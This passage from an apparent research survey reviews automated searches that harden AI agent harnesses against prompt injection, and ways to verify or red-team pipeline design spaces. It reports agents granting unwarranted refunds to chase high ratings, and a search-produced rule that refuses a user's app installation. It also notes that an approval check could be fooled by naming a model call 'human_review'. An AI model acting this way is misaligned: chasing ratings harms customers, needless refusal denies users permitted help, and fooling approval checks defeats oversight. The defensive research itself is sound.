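A narrow search can also improve safety if safety counts toward the score. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harness with four editable parts: a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of failures that earlier edits couldn't fix, and a policy on tool use. The search can revise the contents of these parts but can't change the model, the tasks or the scoring.

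In each round, the harness runs on a set of tasks, some with attacks such as false instructions hidden in a tool's output. A model diagnoses each failure, decides which of the four parts is responsible and proposes a small edit to it. A separate check rejects edits that look like tricks to please the scorer. The new harness replaces the old one only if it is safer and at least as useful. The search used 15 tasks in six versions each, and the researchers reserved 185 others for the final test on Agent-SafetyBench:

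| Harness | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Unsafe behaviour without attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.6 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| Handwritten starting version | 8.6 | 33.5 | 25.7 |
| Best version from the search | 5.5 | 47.6 | 19.8 |

Most of the protection came from the human-written starting version, which cut successful attacks by 26 points. The search cut them by another 3.1 points. The search did more to improve usefulness. The starting version had made the agent worse at its tasks, and the search more than reversed that loss. On AgentHarm, a benchmark the search never used, the harm score fell from 19.8 to 9.8.

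What counts as safer depends on the benchmark, however. In one task, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The starting harness let the agent open the app store and try to install one. The search produced a rule that allows recommendations but blocks installation, because the benchmark counts installing apps for the user as unsafe. Many users would see this as refusing their request. On Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.5 also edited the harness as well as judging the results, so the final harness may reflect some of that model's preferences. The AgentHarm result is stronger evidence because a different model judged it.

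*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches a much wider space, in which a model may rewrite both the written policy and the code that enforces it. On DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the success rate of attacks in which the user makes the harmful request fell from 50.9 to 12.6 percent, and normal task success fell by 3.3 points. With DeepSeek V3.2 on Agent-SafetyBench, the same model and benchmark that SHE used, *EvoSafeHarness* reduced the attack success rate to 4.6 percent, compared with SHE's 5.5. The wider space may have little to do with this difference, because the unprotected agent in *EvoSafeHarness* was already safer, with an attack success rate of 23.8 percent compared with 34.6 in SHE.

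Their experiments also show why adding attack success to the score isn't enough. Refusing everything would block every attack, so they score usefulness separately. A reviewer model that never sees the test tasks also rejects rules that depend on details such as a particular file name. Without the reviewer, the selected harnesses scored at least as well during the search but 19.5 points lower on new tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves the attacks as well, so that the defence can't specialise in resisting a fixed set.

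The search in EvoSafeHarness also deletes safeguards. In one harness for a telephone company's agent, it removed a general safety policy because the policy lowered task success by ten points and stopped no attack that more precise checks had missed. That was sensible for the attacks in the test, but a search would remove a safeguard against a rare harm in the same way if the test didn't include that harm, as Lin and colleagues warned.

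### Whether any of these systems pursued a goal

The pipeline AFlow selected became more dangerous without pursuing a goal. It takes a request, writes three drafts, returns one and stops. It has no tools that act on the world, no memory and no second attempt after seeing a result, so it meets every condition for excluding goal pursuit except the one on enumerated outputs. If the usual route to an outcome were closed, it would not look for another. The harm is in the text it returns, and testing it with harmful requests reveals that harm.

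Another experiment by Shao and colleagues, on memory, comes closest to goal pursuit. They gave models records of past cases, including the success rate of each action, and then a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. When one customer asked only what the exchange policy was, the service agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high ratings before. In one run of 40 such cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted inappropriately in 39 and GPT-5 in 14. No model acted inappropriately without the records.

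In a longer simulation, a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B began with an empty memory and handled 100 rounds of requests. It behaved well until about round 60, when its unsafe replies rose suddenly, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. In the 40 cases, telling models to treat memories only as reference lowered the average rate of inappropriate actions from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

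These agents choose actions by their recorded effect on a rating, which is part of what goal pursuit means here. But the builder supplied the goal, in a prompt that named the service agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment also didn't reverse the ratings, so it can't show whether the agent was pursuing high ratings or just tended to grant refunds. Some models put other considerations first. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Claude Sonnet 4 told them to go to hospital, even though that advice had a low success rate in its records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing.

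Direct measurements of goal-directedness so far seem to cover single models. The grid experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared one model's moves with those of an optimal policy, and Everitt and colleagues also scored individual models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a critique of such measurements, cites work on multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent games between several agents. These diagrams describe a system's incentives, but the behavior of a built pipeline would still have to be measured.

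Everitt and colleagues' score is difficult to apply to a pipeline, because the best result a pipeline could reach depends on how its modules share information and on their separate skills. A low score could therefore mean that the pipeline pursues its goal weakly or that its modules share information poorly. Holding the model fixed, as Shen and colleagues did, would avoid part of this problem. A researcher could run the same model alone and inside the pipeline on tasks where the usual route is blocked, and count how often each finds another route. If only the pipeline did, its pursuit of the goal would come from how the modules are arranged.

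## How can a builder check what a restricted space contains?

Shao and colleagues tested the safety of the pipeline AFlow selected, but a test like that covers only one of the many pipelines the search could have returned. A builder can learn more about the rest of the design space from four kinds of check. Proof by construction and formal verification cover every input a pipeline could receive. Enumeration covers every version of the pipeline, but only on the cases the builder runs. Adversarial search covers only the versions it tries.

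### Proving the structure

The easiest proofs use the rules for assembling a pipeline. Suppose the code numbers the modules and lets each one read only from modules with lower numbers. No pipeline in that space can contain a loop, because a loop would require some module to read from one with the same or a higher number. This proof covers every version and still holds after a model upgrade. A builder can prove the four conditions for the ticket sorter in the same way, by examining the code around the model.

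When the optimizer may draw graphs more freely, a program can check each graph before anyone runs it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph from pipelines written in four common agent frameworks, then looks for dead ends, loops with no way out and exits that no run can reach. It can also check that a person approves every use of a sensitive tool. Suppose the company adds an approval step before *send*, a module that emails refunds. The program leaves out the approval step and searches for a route from the entry to *send*. If it finds one, such as a shortcut for routine cases, some refunds can go out without approval.

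These checks are fast. Checking a graph of 5,000 modules took about 105 milliseconds, and the largest of the researchers' 18 example workflows had 12 modules. The program follows every path, so it can also catch faults that test runs miss. In one workflow, nobody reviewed a drafted email on one of the paths. The random runs never took that path, so only the graph check found the fault. The researchers wrote the 18 workflows themselves and included known defects, so the results don't show how common such faults are.

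The program can only check the graph it extracts. In one framework, it recognizes an approval step by the word "human" in the module's name, so an optimizer that is allowed to name modules could presumably pass the check by naming a model call "human_review". If a pipeline can change its own graph during a run, the program has to check the graph again after each change.

The builder can extend the check to the whole design space by discarding every version that fails it. MermaidFlow's validator did not achieve this because the search could still return a failing graph once the retries ran out. *Lean4Agent* (2026) defines a workflow's nodes, edges, entry and exits in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

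### Verifying behaviour

A graph check can't detect that *draft* promises refunds to everyone. The survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, groups MermaidFlow with SEVerA, a system that restricts a search by what its pipelines do. In *SEVerA* (2026), Banerjee, Xu and colleagues have the user write two conditions. Φ describes the valid inputs, and Ψ describes which outputs are acceptable for a given input. SEVerA keeps a pipeline f only if a verifier can prove that

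for every input x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x)).

A verifier can't prove what a language model will write, so SEVerA puts a guard around each model call.

1. A planner, which is itself a language model, writes a contract that the call's output has to meet. It also writes the code that builds the prompt and a fallback, which is ordinary code that returns an acceptable output without the model.
2. The verifier proves that the fallback always meets the contract.
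3. When the pipeline runs, the guard asks the model for an output and checks it. If the output fails, the guard tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to five times in all.
4. If all five outputs fail, the guard returns the fallback's output.

The verifier then uses the contracts to prove that the whole pipeline meets the user's conditions. SEVerA tunes only pipelines that pass, and the tuning may change the models' weights because the proof holds for any weights. In the company's pipeline, the contract for *draft* might allow a refund offer only if the order database lists the order as eligible. Its fallback might be "A colleague will reply to you tomorrow."

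A person writes the conditions for the whole pipeline, and a model writes the contract for each call. If a contract is too weak, the proof for the whole pipeline fails, so the weak contract doesn't weaken the overall guarantee.

Conditions can express anything that an ordinary program can decide from the input and output. In one of the researchers' tasks, the pipeline adds notes to a program to help a verifier, and Ψ requires that it change nothing else. In another, a customer-service agent has to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account, and a checker tests each tool call against the calls before it. An ordinary program can't decide whether a reply is honest, and even the refund contract needs a program that recognizes a refund offer in any wording.

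Ψ also can't express that a pipeline doesn't pursue closed tickets, because detecting that requires comparing runs under different circumstances, and Ψ relates one input to one output. It can express limits that rule out such pursuit, for example that *Sort* returns one of four labels. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the guard need not reduce what the model inside can compute, because it checks only the final output, not the reasoning before it.

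On the customer-service tasks, with the small open model Qwen3-8B, the percentages were:

| System | Retail: solved | Retail: broke a rule | Airline: solved | Airline: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.3 | 76.3 | 13.2 | 68.4 |
| Handwritten agent with rule checks | 42.2 | 0 | 39.4 | 0 |
| SEVerA's search without the rules | 49.4 | 10.3 | 44.7 | 25.5 |
| SEVerA | 53.6 | 0 | 52.6 | 0 |

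The share of solved tasks rose slightly when the search included the rules. About four more conversations out of 97 were solved in retail, and three more out of 38 for the airline. The fallback supplied the final output in 21.6 percent of airline cases, and it rarely solves a customer's problem.

Verification takes more work than a graph check because someone has to write the conditions and the checkers. On the program-verification tasks, SEVerA took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as the model alone. In a task on recovering formulas from data, it found a verified pipeline for 33 of 35 problems, so a builder may sometimes get no verified pipeline. The conditions also don't limit how many model calls or tokens a pipeline uses, so those need a separate cap.

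The proof also depends on facts that the user supplies and nobody verifies. One such fact, in a printed example, is that for any number up to 1, a higher power never gives a larger result. This is false for −2, whose square is 4. The formula in that example only takes inputs of zero or more, so the mistake is probably harmless there, but the verifier would also have accepted it in a task with negative numbers.

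### Running every version

If the space is a finite menu, the builder can test every version in it. The earlier menu of 10 instructions and 10 example sets for each of two modules gives 10,000 versions. Running each on 50 test cases takes 500,000 pipeline runs, or a million model calls if each module makes one call per run. At an assumed tenth of a cent per call, that costs $1,000. If each call takes two seconds and 100 run at once, they finish in under six hours. GEPA's searches with Qwen3 8B used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, so testing the whole menu takes roughly 70 to 270 times as many.

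The number of runs depends mostly on how many modules and options the space includes. Adding a third module with the same options raises the total to a million versions and 50 million runs. Keeping two modules and halving both lists for each leaves 625 versions and 31,250 runs.

Enumeration covers every version, but it shows only how each one behaved on the cases tested. If every version misbehaved on 5 percent of real tickets, about 770 of the 10,000 would get through 50 randomly chosen tickets without misbehaving. The builder therefore needs cases designed to provoke the misbehaviour, such as tickets for which *retrieve* returns errors. Because a model can answer the same ticket differently each time, important cases need several runs.

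Open text rules out enumeration at any price, because there are far too many possible instructions to run.

### Searching for the behaviour on purpose

A builder who can't run every version can use the optimizer to look for bad ones. The builder keeps the same space and optimizer but changes the score to reward the unwanted behaviour. For the company, the new score might be the share of 20 tickets on which *retrieve* fails and *draft* tells the customer the matter is resolved. The scoring files need the same protection as in any other search.

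If the search finds such a version, the space contains it, and the builder can read its instruction. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score, they kept the search from simply returning "answer wrongly". They evolved the instruction on competition problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on the 30 problems from 2025, five times each. AgentBreeder's "red" mode applies the same idea to whole scaffolds. In *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026), GEPA can also evolve code that builds test inputs, so a builder could search for both the tickets that bring out the behaviour and the instructions that cause it.

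If the search finds nothing, the builder knows only that this optimizer found nothing within that budget. GEPA's average gain roughly halved when it refined only the current best version, so a builder using that rule might have concluded that the space didn't contain the better prompts. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changes which feedback the search uses, and with the same number of runs it reached higher average scores than standard GEPA on all six benchmarks during the search. The model that writes the proposals may also refuse to write an instruction that deceives customers, so the builder should check its replies for refusals before treating a failed search as evidence that the space contains no such instruction.

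A builder can test the search by picking a bad instruction they already know about, such as "always tell the customer that the matter is resolved", and seeing whether the search finds anything equivalent from a clean start. If it doesn't, its failure to find other bad instructions is little evidence that the space contains none.

Random sampling estimates how rare bad versions are. If the builder draws 2,000 instructions independently from the proposing model and none causes misbehavior, the builder can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.15 percent of the model's proposals are bad. Selection can still make bad instructions many times more common among those the optimizer keeps.

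### What to write down

A claim that a search "found no unsafe pipeline" means little unless readers know what it searched. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, makes a similar point about claims that an optimizer found the best prompt. Shu asks for a report to state the grammar (which prompts the rules allow), the edit operators (how the optimizer makes a new version from an old one), the objective, the budget, evidence that the search covered the region the claim is about, and how strong the resulting claim is. For example, scoring 100 versions shows only which of those 100 is best.

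Shu distinguishes the versions a search has any chance of visiting from those it visits with at least some chosen probability. The second set is more useful for pipelines. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so nearly the whole space would be in the first set.

The evidence comes from a toy benchmark with 101 candidates, so the true best is known. A search that made only local improvements reached the region around the best candidate in 21 percent of runs, compared with 99 percent for random draws from the whole space. The small space favors random draws, since 45 tries cover about a third of the candidates. Still, the benchmark shows how a search can settle on a good candidate in one region and never visit a better one elsewhere. A search could miss a dangerous candidate in the same way.

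For the company's adversarial search, with invented figures, the report might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Three fixed modules. Only *draft*'s instruction can change, up to 300 words. *Draft* can't send email. |
| Edit operators | A named version of a language model rewrites the instruction after reading three transcripts. |
| Objective | The share of 20 tickets with a failing *retrieve* on which *draft* tells the customer that the matter is resolved. |
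| Budget | 2,000 runs, enough to score 100 instructions. |
| Evidence of coverage | Three searches with different proposing models. Two of them rediscovered a known bad instruction. |
| Result | Apart from that instruction, no version exceeded 1 ticket in 20. |
| Supported claim | These searches visited no other version that does this often. |

The table doesn't show that the space contains no other such version. To establish that, the company would need a proof or a menu small enough that it could run every version.

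### When to check again

A new model, tool or operator affects each check differently:

| Check | After a new model | After a new tool or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Structural proof | Still holds | Repeat it, and look inside the new part for loops and memory |
| Verified contracts | Still hold, unless a checker uses the model | Write a contract for the new part and verify again |
| Enumeration | Run everything again | Run every combination that contains the new part |
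| Adversarial search | Repeat it | Repeat it |

A small addition to a menu takes fewer runs to check than a new model. An eleventh instruction for one module adds 1,000 combinations, or 50,000 runs, while a new model means repeating all 500,000 runs. The builder also needs to repeat the adversarial search when a better proposing model or a larger budget becomes available, even if the pipeline hasn't changed.

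The company should keep every bad instruction that a search finds and every ticket that reveals a fault. Agrawal and colleagues suggest reusing adversarial prompts as regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to catch old faults that return. Running 30 saved instructions on 20 tickets takes 600 runs, so the company can do it the day a new model arrives, before paying for a full search. It should also specify the exact model version in its settings, because a provider may update the model without changing its name.
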